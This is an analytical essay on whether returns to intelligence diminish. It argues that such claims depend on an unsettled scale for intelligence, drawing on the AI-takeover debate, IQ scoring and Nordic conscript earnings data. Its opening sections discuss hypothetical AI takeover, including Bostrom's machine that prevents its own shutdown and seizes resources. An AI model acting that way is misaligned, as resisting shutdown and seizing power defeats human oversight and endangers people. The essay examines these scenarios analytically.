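# Returns to intelligence and the missing scale for intelligence

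## What a claim about returns to intelligence says and what scale it needs

Returns to intelligence are the gains in some outcome, such as money, influence or games won, that a person, animal or AI system gets from being more intelligent while its other resources stay the same. Returns diminish if each equal increase in intelligence adds less to the outcome than the one before. The phrase comes up most often in arguments over whether advanced AI could take power away from humanity, where some people believe that returns diminish steeply and others see no sign of it. Both positions describe the shape of a curve that plots the outcome against intelligence. Drawing that curve requires a numerical scale for each, and nobody has settled what the scale for intelligence should be.

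### The dispute over AI takeover

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania (2023) argues for diminishing returns to intelligence. He criticises a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a company builds a machine far more intelligent than people and gives it the goal of maximising the number of paperclips. The machine has reason to stop anyone from turning it off and to use all the matter it can reach, including people, as raw material. Hanania thinks the story tacitly assumes that more intelligence keeps bringing more power.

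Hanania thinks extra intelligence might not help when a problem is too easy or too hard. Once an agent understands that five times five is twenty-five, being cleverer doesn't improve that understanding. At the other extreme, he doubts that a genius would have better advice than an ordinarily clever person on how the United States could bring democracy to China. He is sure that no amount of cleverness, at least within the range we are used to, would make Xi Jinping resign and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. In his view, extra intelligence helps only with problems between these extremes, and people overrate this middle range because it is where they compete with one another.

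Hanania places world conquest towards the hard end. A program can't practise it in an exact simulation, as a chess program can practise chess. Social complexity also grows faster than the number of people involved. For example, a party of three contains three pairs of guests, and a party of six contains fifteen. If the machine instead proceeds by small steps, each step is harder than the last. A machine that can fool a few engineers may not be able to take over a state, and delay gives humans and rival AI systems time to respond. Hanania says that he has low confidence in all this and is a novice on AI.

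The economics writer Noah Smith discussed several newer versions of the view in a July 2026 post that Asia Times republished. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, yet Smith observed that employment had not been greatly disrupted and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Some people blame regulation and other frictions for this, while others suspect that the returns to intelligence itself are limited. François Chollet, who specialises in measuring AI capability, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that in many fields people already perform close to the limit that chance imposes. Clifford Sosin holds that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts without producing new ones.

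Smith leaves the question open, and adds that AI could transform production even if returns to individual intelligence diminish. He imagines a rare-earth refinery that records everything its workers do. Software could use the recordings to find many small improvements, relying on speed and the volume of data rather than exceptional intelligence. Copying could also transform production without smarter systems, because a thousand copies of one system add labour, and returns to labour are a different quantity from returns to intelligence. So someone can hold that returns to intelligence are flat above the human level and still expect a large population of fast, tireless copies to outperform people.

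The best-known argument on the other side comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reasons that if returns diminished steeply, each improvement in our ancestors' brains should have taken far longer to evolve than the one before. He sees no sign of this, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also points out that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do far more, including travel to the Moon.

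Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold figure "tells us very little", although people often compare this modest difference in brains with the enormous difference in power. Most of the difference between the species, he argues, almost certainly lies in how the brain works and not in its size. He finds an argument about energy more informative. A body has a limited energy supply, and natural selection shifts energy between organs until the last unit used by each brings the same gain in offspring. The human brain takes roughly 20% of the supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If further thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Over the course of hominid evolution, brains grew instead. It follows that better brain design raised the value of giving the brain still more energy, and that returns, measured in offspring,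 were not sharply diminishing over that period.

Brain size also has to be measured on a chosen scale, and whether a factor of four is "modest" depends on which one. A human brain is larger than a chimpanzee brain by three chimpanzee brain volumes, or by two doublings. Two species also give only two points, and curves of every shape pass through two points. The fossil argument has three species, which is enough for a bend to appear, and it measures one axis in years. But "improvement in hominid brains" has no unit, and the argument works only if the two improvements it compares are about equal in size. Yudkowsky admits that this is hard to quantify.

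The energy argument avoids this problem because it doesn't need to measure intelligence. It relates energy, which has units, to offspring, which can be counted. Yudkowsky notes that this chain has two links, from brain to cognition and from cognition to offspring, and that evidence about the whole chain doesn't show how much each link contributes. Separating their contributions would require a unit of cognition.

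Yudkowsky himself raises a further objection. Humans differ from chimpanzees in more than individual intelligence. There are far more of us, and we have language and writing, so knowledge builds up over generations. The Moon landing depended on all of these. The more of it we attribute to numbers and language, the less we can attribute to better individual brains. And if learning to pool knowledge was a threshold that a species crosses once, a further increase in intelligence need not bring another jump of the same kind. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only a little way past the threshold, since we cannot copy skills directly from one head to another, and that he is extremely sceptical that every large threshold lies in our past. The growth record alone can do little to settle this. But I think the objection shows fairly clearly that the comparison breaks the condition in the definition,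 because humans and chimpanzees do not have equal resources apart from their intelligence.

Returns to intelligence affect whether an AI system could take power. A system that tried would face governments and companies that hold nearly all the money, land, weapons and legal authority, so it could win only if its advantage in intelligence outweighed their advantage in everything else. Those resources would keep them in control even against a much more intelligent opponent if extra intelligence added little power, but would give them little protection if it added a lot.

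People often confuse two related curves with this one. The first, Yudkowsky's main subject, is how much an AI system could improve AI systems, including itself, by applying its intelligence to the task. The second is how much capability a developer gets from more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. In a model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, those returns shrink substantially over time, at least on prominent capability metrics, according to the research brief on their work (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026)). That result does not imply that power also has diminishing returns to compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of capability, and that each point of capability multiplies an agent's power by ten. Power then rises in proportion to compute, even though the returns of capability to compute diminish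 severely.

### Returns, saturation and ceilings

The curve *y* = *f*(*x*) relates an agent's intelligence, *x*, to the outcome, *y*, with other resources held fixed. The marginal return at a given *x* is the slope of the curve there, which is the extra outcome per extra unit of intelligence. Returns diminish if the slope falls as *x* grows (a concave curve), are constant if the slope stays the same (a straight line), and increase if the slope rises (a convex curve).

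Elasticity is the percentage change in the outcome that goes with a one per cent change in intelligence. If the outcome is the square root of intelligence, the elasticity is one half at every level of intelligence, so one per cent more intelligence raises the outcome by about half a per cent.

An outcome saturates when it has almost stopped rising as intelligence grows. A ceiling is a level that the outcome cannot exceed, however much intelligence grows. Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. If the outcome *y* is the logarithm of intelligence *x*, each tenfold increase in *x* adds the same amount to *y*, so returns diminish everywhere, but *y* eventually passes any given level. If instead *y* = 100(1 − 2<sup>−*x*</sup>), each added point of intelligence closes half the remaining distance to 100. The outcome then has a ceiling of 100 and is already above 99 by *x* = 7.

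In these terms, Hanania's easy problem is one where everyone is at the ceiling, and his hard problem is a flat stretch near the floor. The two are less alike than he makes them out to be. An agent that has fully grasped five times five has nothing left to gain, but a flat stretch near the floor may only mean that every agent tried so far falls short of what the problem requires. No chimpanzee makes any progress on linear algebra, for example, but a sample of chimpanzees wouldn't show that intelligence is useless for it.

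### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual account of what numbers on a scale mean comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members still disagreed, mostly over the word "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed that measuring means assigning numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules give different kinds of scale. One can tell which kind a scale is by how far one can change its numbers without losing the information they carry.

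The numbers on an ordinal scale represent only the order of the things measured. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. Any other set of numbers that keeps the same order works just as well, and switching to such a set is an order-preserving rescaling.

An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the standard example. The steps from 10 to 20 degrees and from 20 to 30 degrees are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. Because the zero is arbitrary, 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. The only changes an interval scale allows are multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding a constant to all of them.

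A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only way to rescale it without losing information is to multiply every value by the same positive number. Length is on a ratio scale, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

Stevens listed intelligence among the ordinal scales and said that psychologists try to bring such scales close to interval scales. This requires an operation that establishes when two differences are equal. Thermometer makers established this for temperature by matching equal steps to equal expansions of a fluid. Narens (1981) points out that assuming a type of scale for a variable means making implicit empirical assumptions about the variable. Anyone who treats points of intelligence as equal steps is therefore making a factual claim, which needs support.

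Stevens also held that researchers should use only statistics that do not change when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another, as restated in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). Psychologists routinely break this rule by averaging ordinal scores, and Stevens conceded that doing so often leads to fruitful results. If the steps between scores are slightly uneven, the error in an average can be small. But a claim about diminishing returns is about the size of those steps, so any unevenness directly affects the conclusion.

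Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the scheme to AI. A model's place on a leaderboard is ordinal, because it shows that one model is better than another but not by how much. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a hidden ability from patterns of answers to test questions. Training time, energy use and the number of a model's parameters are on ratio scales, but they measure what went into a system or how big it is, not how intelligent it is.

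Perrier also raises a deeper worry that one system may be better at some tasks and worse at others, in which case there may be no single ordering of systems, let alone a spacing between them. The discussion below assumes an ordering that everyone in the takeover dispute accepts, but the problem of spacing remains.

### Four agents on three scales

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, ordered from least to most intelligent, have equal resources and produce 10, 40, 60 and 70 units of something countable. If someone scores their intelligence 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first extra point adds 30 units of output, the second adds 20 and the third adds 10, so returns diminish.

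Someone else might score the four agents 1, 4, 6 and 7. Their order and outputs stay the same, but the 30 units between A and B are now spread over three points, the 20 between B and C over two, and the 10 between C and D over one. Each point adds 10 units, so returns are constant.

A third person scores them 1, 7, 9 and 9.5. On this scale, the first step is 6 points and brings 5 units per point, the second is 2 points and brings 10 units per point, and the last is half a point and brings 20 units per point, so returns increase.

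| Agent | Output | Scores 1, 2, 3, 4: gain per point | Scores 1, 4, 6, 7: gain per point | Scores 1, 7, 9, 9.5: gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | – | – |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 70 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Returns | | diminishing | constant | increasing |

Nothing about the agents differs between the columns. They would win the same contests and earn the same money.

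For any set of agents whose output rises with intelligence, we can choose new intelligence scores that make output follow any rising curve *g* exactly, as long as *g* covers the same range of outputs. Each agent gets the score at which *g* reaches that agent's output, so the agents keep their old order.

Calculus gives the reason. Let *z* be the new score and *x* = *h*(*z*) the old one. Then

*d*²*y*/*dz*² = *f*″(*x*)·*h*′(*z*)² + *f*′(*x*)·*h*″(*z*).

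The first term has the sign of the old curvature, but the second, which comes from nonlinearity in the change of scale, can outweigh it. If the change of scale is linear, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, *h*″ is zero and the sign of the curvature does not change. A claim of diminishing returns therefore requires an interval scale, but not a stronger one.

The scores 1, 7, 9, 9.5 are arbitrary and were chosen to get a result, but the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 are no better justified. They are just the ranks, and they look natural because counting is familiar. The scores 1, 4, 6, 7 are the outputs divided by ten, so using them defines intelligence by the outcome and makes constant returns true by definition. Preferring one column over another requires a reason for the spacing that does not come from the outputs.

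The problem arises even with established scales. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, it would be very unclear what numbers to assign to them, and progress could be convex on one scale and concave on another. His example is chess, where the same history of improvement is roughly linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, both of which are in ordinary use. Ord thinks far fewer people recognise this problem than recognise the lack of an agreed concept of intelligence.

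Ord is concerned with growth over time, and he finds that some conclusions about it also survive a change of measure. If a measure grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends on the measure as well as the machine. But if the measure were to reach infinity by some date, its logarithm would do so by the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does, and switching between similar measures does not change whether growth becomes infinite in finite time.

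### What survives a change of scale

The same sorting is possible for returns to intelligence. The table gives the weakest kind of scale that each claim requires on each axis.

| Claim | Intelligence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| D does better than B | none | ordinal |
| More intelligent agents do better | ordinal | ordinal |
| D produces 30 units more than B | none | interval |
| No agent can exceed a given level | none | ordinal |
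| Returns diminish | interval | interval |
| Returns start to diminish at a given point | interval | interval |
| D is twice as intelligent as B | ratio | none |
| One per cent more intelligence brings half a per cent more output | ratio | ratio |

Claims about named agents need no intelligence scale. The practical question about takeover is of this kind, because it concerns what a particular AI system could do against particular people with particular resources. The answer doesn't depend on whether the curve of returns to intelligence bends between those people and the AI.

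Rescaling intelligence also leaves exactly flat stretches flat. If C and D produced the same output, no rescaling would make D's extra intelligence raise output. Hanania's claim that on some problems nobody's intelligence makes any difference is therefore meaningful without a scale, and so is his guess that such problems outnumber the rest. His phrase "massive diminishing returns" is not meaningful until he says which steps in intelligence count as equal. Whether a stretch is nearly flat also depends on the scale, since a rescaling can squeeze a long, slow rise into a short, steep one. The only safe claim about saturation is how far the outcome is below its ceiling, if it has one.

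One comparison of curves also holds whatever intelligence scores we choose. Suppose that the four agents score 10, 20, 30 and 40 at a second activity. If we plot their output in the first activity against their output in the second, the curve bends downwards. The choice of intelligence scores does not affect this plot, because intelligence does not appear in it. So if both outcomes have units of their own, "returns diminish faster in politics than in chess" can be a sound claim even though "returns diminish in politics" is not.

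Rescaling intelligence does not change whether output has a ceiling, but a finite stretch of data cannot establish that there is one. In the earlier example, four agents produced 10, 40, 60 and 70. If a fifth produces 75, each later gain could be half the one before, so that 5 is followed by 2.5 and 1.25. Output would then approach 80 but never pass it. The gains after the fourth agent could also be 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, which gives the same output for the fifth agent. These gains shrink too, but their sum has no limit, so the seventh agent passes 80 and the thirty-fourth passes 100. The first five outputs are identical in the two cases, and the sixth would be 77.5 in one and about 78.3 in the other, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. The five outputs also don't rule out a higher threshold beyond which output rises sharply.

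The opposite mistake is also possible. Ord describes how exponential growth often turns out to have been the start of an S-curve. In the simplest model, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the distance to the ceiling already covered, so a process that has covered one per cent grows only one per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling.

Sound claims about ceilings rest on knowledge of the outcome being measured. For example, a market share cannot exceed 100%. Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Such arguments establish a limit without data on how well agents of different intelligence perform. They seldom show how close people already are to the limit, which is what Hanania and Yudkowsky disagree about.

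### The outcome needs a scale too

The outcomes so far have been countable, but power is not. When power is the outcome, the vertical axis lacks a scale just as the horizontal one does. Hanania describes a path to world domination that goes from a few engineers to a company, a state and the world. Each step adds one if power is measured in steps, but vastly more than all the earlier steps combined if it is measured in people controlled. An agent that advanced one step for every added unit of intelligence would have constant returns by the first measure and sharply increasing returns by the second.

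More realistic outcomes behave the same way. Ord compares reliability, the percentage of answers a system gets right, with the mean time between failures, how long it goes on average before making a mistake. Suppose three successive systems get 90%, 99% and 99.9% of their tasks right. The first improvement adds 9 percentage points and the second adds 0.9, which looks like diminishing returns. But the systems average one mistake in every 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks, so the first improvement adds 90 tasks per mistake and the second adds 900. If a system became perfectly reliable, its reliability would be 100% and its mean time between failures would be infinite.

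The vertical axis is the easier half of the problem, because someone who says which outcome matters, and in what units, has usually fixed it. For takeover, a reasonable choice is the probability that the AI system ends up in control. Probability has a fixed scale with a maximum of one, so the curve must eventually level off on any intelligence scale without a top score. It could level off where the system is almost certain to win, or at a small chance of winning that more intelligence doesn't improve.

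## IQ scores and success in life

IQ is the most familiar attempt to put intelligence on a numerical scale, and people who think that returns to intelligence diminish often make their case in IQ points. Researchers have also collected plenty of data matching young people's test scores to their jobs and incomes decades later. These data can show whether people with higher scores do better, but it is harder to show whether returns diminish, because the distance between two IQ scores is set by convention.

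### How IQ scores work

A test maker gives the same questions to a large sample of people of one age group and ranks them by number of right answers. The test maker then converts each rank to the score at the same rank on a normal curve (bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two thirds of scores between 85 and 115. Someone who beats half the sample gets 100, someone who beats 84% gets 115, and someone who beats 97.7% gets 130. The score depends only on rank, so the third person gets 130 whether they answered two more questions correctly than the second person or twelve more.

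An IQ score therefore tells us how rare a performance is among people of the same age.

| IQ | Share of people at or above it | About one person in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 115 | 16% | 6 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 145 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 160 | 0.003% | 32,000 |
| 175 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

Above an IQ of 100, each 15-point step increases the rarity of a score by a larger factor than the step before. Scores of at least 115 are about 3 times as rare as scores of at least 100, and scores of at least 160 are about 43 times as rare as scores of at least 145. Nothing in the scoring procedure makes these steps equal amounts of intelligence.

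Scores based on rank can hide how far apart people are, as an example with income shows. Suppose the median earner in some country makes €30,000 and income doubles with each standard deviation up the ranking. If a statistician treated incomes the way test makers treat right answers, an "income quotient" of 100 would correspond to €30,000, 115 to €60,000, 130 to €120,000, 145 to €240,000 and 160 to €480,000. Each step is 15 points, but the first is worth €30,000 and the last €240,000. We can see this because we can measure income in euros as well as ranks, whereas nobody has an equivalent unit for intelligence. Intelligence may be distributed like height, which roughly follows a normal curve, or like income, which doesn't. The bell shape of IQ scores isn't evidence either way, because test makers impose it regardless of how right answers are distributed.

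The score also depends on which group the test maker ranks. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, describes an example from the Finnish military, which grades its conscripts from 1 to 9, with each category half a standard deviation wide. For years the military kept the borders between categories fixed while conscripts' results improved, and the average grade rose from 5.05 to 5.87. It then apparently reset the borders in 1996. The average fell to 5.17 within a year, although the conscripts had done better than their predecessors on every part of the test.

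A sample of 2,000 people would contain about three with an IQ above 145 and, most likely, nobody above 160, so scores that high already rest on extrapolation. The top scorer among the eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would belong to one person in 10<sup>40</sup>, and an IQ of 10,000 to one in a number with more than 94,000 digits. No population contains such a person, so these scores don't describe any level of intelligence. Hanania gives a fly an IQ of 4 and an ape 40, and suggests a thousand or a million for a superintelligence, though he concedes that the scale doesn't mean anything that far up. The scale fails just as badly at the bottom, because an IQ of 4 is the score of the lowest-ranked person in about 13 billion and doesn't describe a fly's intelligence.

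### Does 160 beat 120?

Hanania expects a person with an IQ of 120 to give better advice on bringing democracy to China than a person with an IQ of 80, but he thinks a person with an IQ of 160 may do no better than one with 120. He says the same of predicting world GDP in 2250.

Both comparisons cover 40 IQ points, but the step from 80 to 120 passes 82% of the population, and the step from 120 to 160 passes 9%. Suppose we could grade the advice and found that it improved by 8 marks over the first step and 2 over the second. The gain per IQ point would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, while the gain per percentile would rise from about 0.1 to 0.22. Percentiles carry the same information as IQ scores, yet returns would diminish on one scale and increase on the other. The curve would be flat between 120 and 160 on both scales only if the person with 160 gave no better advice than the person with 120.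 Hanania offers an intuition about this, but no data.

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that if greater ability to process information still brought large gains at human levels, people far above the average should have a distinct advantage as chief executives and political leaders. That doesn't seem to be the case. They cited figures that place chief executives only about one standard deviation above the mean, or roughly an IQ of 115. They guessed that going from two to three standard deviations above the mean would help a chief executive less than it would help a mathematician.

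One person in 32,000 has an IQ at least four standard deviations above the mean, so a large country has enough such people to run a hundred large companies. The chief executives of those companies don't all come from this group, perhaps because extra intelligence adds little to running a company. It may also be that boards can't recognise it, that they care more about other qualities, or that many of the cleverest people would rather do mathematics.

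Selection can even hide the whole return to intelligence. For example, a company might promote to manager anyone whose scores for intelligence and persistence add up to at least ten, and its managers' success might be proportional to that sum. Most of the managers would have a sum close to ten, so the most intelligent would tend to be the least persistent and would perform no better than the others. A researcher who studied only these managers would conclude that intelligence didn't help in the job, even though each point of intelligence adds as much to success as a point of persistence.

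### Top earners in Sweden

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where military service was compulsory for men and the state keeps wage registers. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched men's conscription test scores to their wages. Its sample was 59,387 Swedish-born men who took the test at 18 or 19 and had eleven years of recorded wages around age 40, according to the sampling passage reproduced in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). On average, 94% of each cohort enlisted in the years used, so the test was not limited to men who wanted a military career.

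Men with higher wages had clearly higher scores, but the average score stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income, though they earned twice as much as the next 2 or 3% (Linköping University, 2023). The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker.

Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by wage and computed the average ability in each group, so their result doesn't show that intelligence stops raising wages at about IQ 115. Testing that would require sorting the men by ability and computing the average wage in each group. The two methods produce different curves, and one can be flat where the other is steep.

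In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 9,000 are ordinary, 900 are bright and 100 are brilliant. The usual wage is €30,000, but 0.1% of the ordinary people, 5% of the bright and 20% of the brilliant get jobs that pay €60,000. These jobs go to 74 people, of whom 9 are ordinary, 45 bright and 20 brilliant. A lottery then doubles the pay of one in ten of them. Because the lottery is independent of ability, we should expect the same mixture among those who earn €120,000 as among those who earn €60,000. Average ability therefore stops rising with pay above €60,000, and most people at both levels are bright rather than brilliant.

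When the same people are grouped by ability, the average wage is €30,036 for the ordinary, €31,800 for the bright and €37,200 for the brilliant. Wages rise by about €1,760 from ordinary to bright and by €5,400 from bright to brilliant. If the three groups are evenly spaced in ability, returns increase as ability rises, even though ability plateaus among top earners in the same population.

Luck can even make average ability fall at the highest levels of success. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Denrell and Liu in which simulated agents go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Without this feedback, an agent's successes rise linearly with its skill. With strong feedback, the agents with the most successes have less skill on average than those with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled agents still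 do well, but moderately skilled agents are far more common, and some of them get ahead through an early lucky streak. Keuschnigg and colleagues expected a plateau for similar reasons, citing family resources and lucky breaks early in a career.

In the Swedish data, the test score is a poor guide to who earns the most among men who already earn a lot. University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed out that the work covered only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills. The work also measured wages, but the richest people often get much of their income from companies they own.

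### The same curve in Finland

Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. In a draft note, which he marks as very preliminary, he uses test scores for 476,000 men, about 80% of the native-born men in the cohorts he studied, and follows 336,000 of them through every year from age 35 to 45. In the lower 90% of earners, the curve looks very similar to the Swedish one, flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and rising after that. In the top tenth it gets steeper, whereas the Swedish curve flattens. The average man at the 80th percentile of earnings was at the 60th percentile of the test, the average man at the 90th was at the 68th, and the average man in the top 1% was at the 80th.

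Terviö finds no convincing explanation for this difference and calls it a mystery. Statistics Finland replaces every wage in the top percentile with the median of that percentile, but this should make a rise at the top harder to see, so it is unlikely to explain the Finnish rise. Terviö considers whether the two countries separate wages from capital income differently, and whether some future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously. Until someone explains the difference, the Swedish plateau is weak support for any general claim about top earners, and even weaker support for one about intelligence.

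Critics can also question whether the test separates high scorers well enough. On a nine-point scale, the highest grade should begin 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, at an IQ of about 126, so men with IQs of 130 and 160 get the same grade. About 15% of the men in the Swedish sample got an 8 or a 9, compared with the 11% that such a scale is designed to give, so the top grades were even less selective than intended. Such a test is therefore almost no use for Hanania's comparison of an IQ of 120 with one of 160.

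But that ceiling probably didn't cause the plateau. It lies at an average grade of about 7.4, well below the top grade of 9, and the shape of the Finnish curve hardly changed when Terviö replaced the nine grades with finely graded scores. He also notes that in Sweden the share of men with the highest grade falls steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings. A ceiling would hide differences between very able men, but this alone would not make top grades rarer among the highest earners. In Finland the share of men with the highest grade keeps rising, to 29% in the top percentile.

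Terviö also sorts the men by test score. Their average earnings rank rises in almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of the test and slightly faster above that. Returns therefore look constant over most of the range when test scores are shown as percentiles, but the same data show diminishing returns on an IQ scale. The 50th and 60th percentiles are 3.8 IQ points apart, while the 80th and 90th are 6.6 points apart. If both steps bring the same rise in earnings rank, the gain per IQ point in the upper step is less than 60% of the gain in the lower one. Terviö also finds that the steepening at the top is more visible when earnings are measured in euros instead of ranks.

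Even this curve isn't quite a curve of returns as defined earlier, since it doesn't hold other resources fixed. The Finnish military also gives conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Scores on these questions have a 0.41 correlation with the cognitive scores (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and their relation to earnings has nearly the same shape. So some of the apparent return to intelligence may come from traits like self-confidence.

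### Very high scorers

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no threshold above which intelligence stops mattering or does harm, contrary to the popular idea that there is one at an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four studies that followed representative groups in the United States and Britain, 48,558 people in all, with the earliest data from 1957. Higher ability in youth was associated with better outcomes on most of the occupational, educational, health and social measures they examined.

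They also tested whether the relationships were straight lines. Allowing for a curve explained, on average, only another 0.1% of the variation between people, and most of the bends they found were tiny or did not appear in another cohort. This is good evidence about the range where most people are, but a representative sample of 48,558 people should contain only about 65 with IQs above 145 and one or two above 160. Even a sharp bend there would be hard to see in a statistic computed over the whole sample. Whether a relationship is straight or curved also depends on the scale used to measure ability.

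*Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) compared test results at age 10 with finances at age 46 for 5,858 people born in Britain in a single week of 1970, taking account of family background and adult income. Most financial outcomes moved in one direction as ability rose. Consumer debt was an exception, and was lower among both the least and the most able than among those in between. Stretching the ability scale can't turn this rise and fall into a steady rise, so the finding doesn't depend on having an interval scale. Having little debt can mean either that someone doesn't need to borrow or that nobody will lend to them, so the result isn't evidence that intelligence stops bringing financial benefits.

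The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth looked for people at the far end of the range by testing children at about 13 and following those who scored roughly in the top 1%. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) compares the study's highest-scoring group, at the level of one child in 10,000 or above, with its lowest-scoring group. As adults, the highest-scoring group were much more likely to have earned a doctorate or similar degree, published a literary or scientific work, gained tenure at a research university or obtained a patent. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021) cites several follow-ups with the same pattern.

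These results count against the threshold hypothesis, which says that talent beyond a certain level adds nothing to creative achievement. People with higher test scores can have a better chance of becoming eminent even if most of them never do. For example, if 2% of one group and 6% of another get a patent, members of the second group are three times as likely to get one, even though 94% of them don't. Some defenders of the hypothesis cite Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, many of whom never became eminent, but that could also happen if more talent kept improving the chances of eminence.

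On an IQ scale, the top 1% begins at about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156. The follow-ups cover much of the range from 120 to 160 and find that more intelligence still helps there. Hanania could accept this, because he allows that a genius may make a discovery in theoretical physics that an ordinarily clever person couldn't. People earn patents and tenure for that kind of work. Nobody has followed a comparable group to see whether they were better at achieving political goals, such as bringing democracy to China.

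The steepness of the returns in this group again depends on the scale. The 21 IQ points between the group's threshold and the one-in-10,000 level amount to less than one percentile, so on a percentile scale, very large gains would seem to come from almost no increase in intelligence. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* points out that grades keep rising with ability even within the top 1%, but need not rise at a constant rate. It also discusses preliminary evidence for a level of ability below which students do badly in very difficult courses even if their other grades are good. Such a course would look like one of Hanania's hopeless problems to anyone who tested only students below that level.

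### From people to machines

The studies above cover only the human range of intelligence, while the takeover dispute concerns systems that may be far more capable than any person. Within a narrow range, other factors can easily decide the outcome. If two cars have top speeds of 180 and 200 kilometres an hour, traffic lights determine which one crosses a city first. A survey of such cars would find no return to top speed, but it would be a poor guide to how quickly a helicopter could make the trip.

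One reply to Barak and Edelman argued that if people's abilities at long-term planning lie close together compared with the full range of possible abilities, luck and circumstance would outweigh the differences between candidates for a chief executive's job. Leaders might then be no cleverer than their rivals, and a much better planner could still beat them all. Barak and Edelman accepted that they couldn't rule out a jump at "IQ 1000 (or whatever the equivalent)", but saw no evidence for one. They also had a theoretical reason to doubt it. In computer science, the single important threshold is universality, the point at which a machine can run any program given enough time and memory. Past that point, they argued, the complexity of any single unit no longer limits what the whole system can do.

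The universality argument works better for what a system can compute eventually than for what it can compute in the time available. A person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a modern chess program's calculation, but would run out of time before choosing the first move. Speed also matters in a contest for power, so universality doesn't show that the gains from further intelligence are small.

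Nobody can simply extend the curve of success against IQ to higher scores, as they might extend a curve of crop yield to larger amounts of fertiliser. An AI system can take an IQ test, and a tester can report the score a human would get for the same answers. Once the system answers every question correctly, the test can't measure any further improvement. Testers could use harder questions to rank it against other machines, but they couldn't convert those ranks into IQ points, which are based on ranks among humans.

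### Test scores on other scales

In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) used real test data to show how much a result can depend on the choice of scale. Fryer and Levitt had earlier found that the gap in average reading scores between black and white children in American schools was modest at the start of kindergarten and widened sharply over the next few years, which led people to ask what schools were doing wrong. Bond and Lang asked whether the gap would still widen if the scores were reported on a different scale.

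Claims that a gap has grown have the same weakness as claims that returns diminish, because both compare steps at different places on a scale. Bond and Lang illustrate this with two tests, each covering three skills that pupils learn in order. The first covers reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading. The second covers reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin. Each test is scored from 0 to 3 by counting the skills a pupil has learned. But most people would consider the last step on the first test large, and on the second would value English far more than either Latin skill.

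They took the scores from two American surveys and searched for rescalings that made the gap grow as much or as little as possible while keeping the children in the same order on each test. The gaps below are in standard deviations.

| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten class of 1998–99, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Same, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
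| Same, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| Children of an earlier survey's participants, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| Same, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Same, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |

In the second survey, then, one scale has black children falling far behind and another has them almost catching up.

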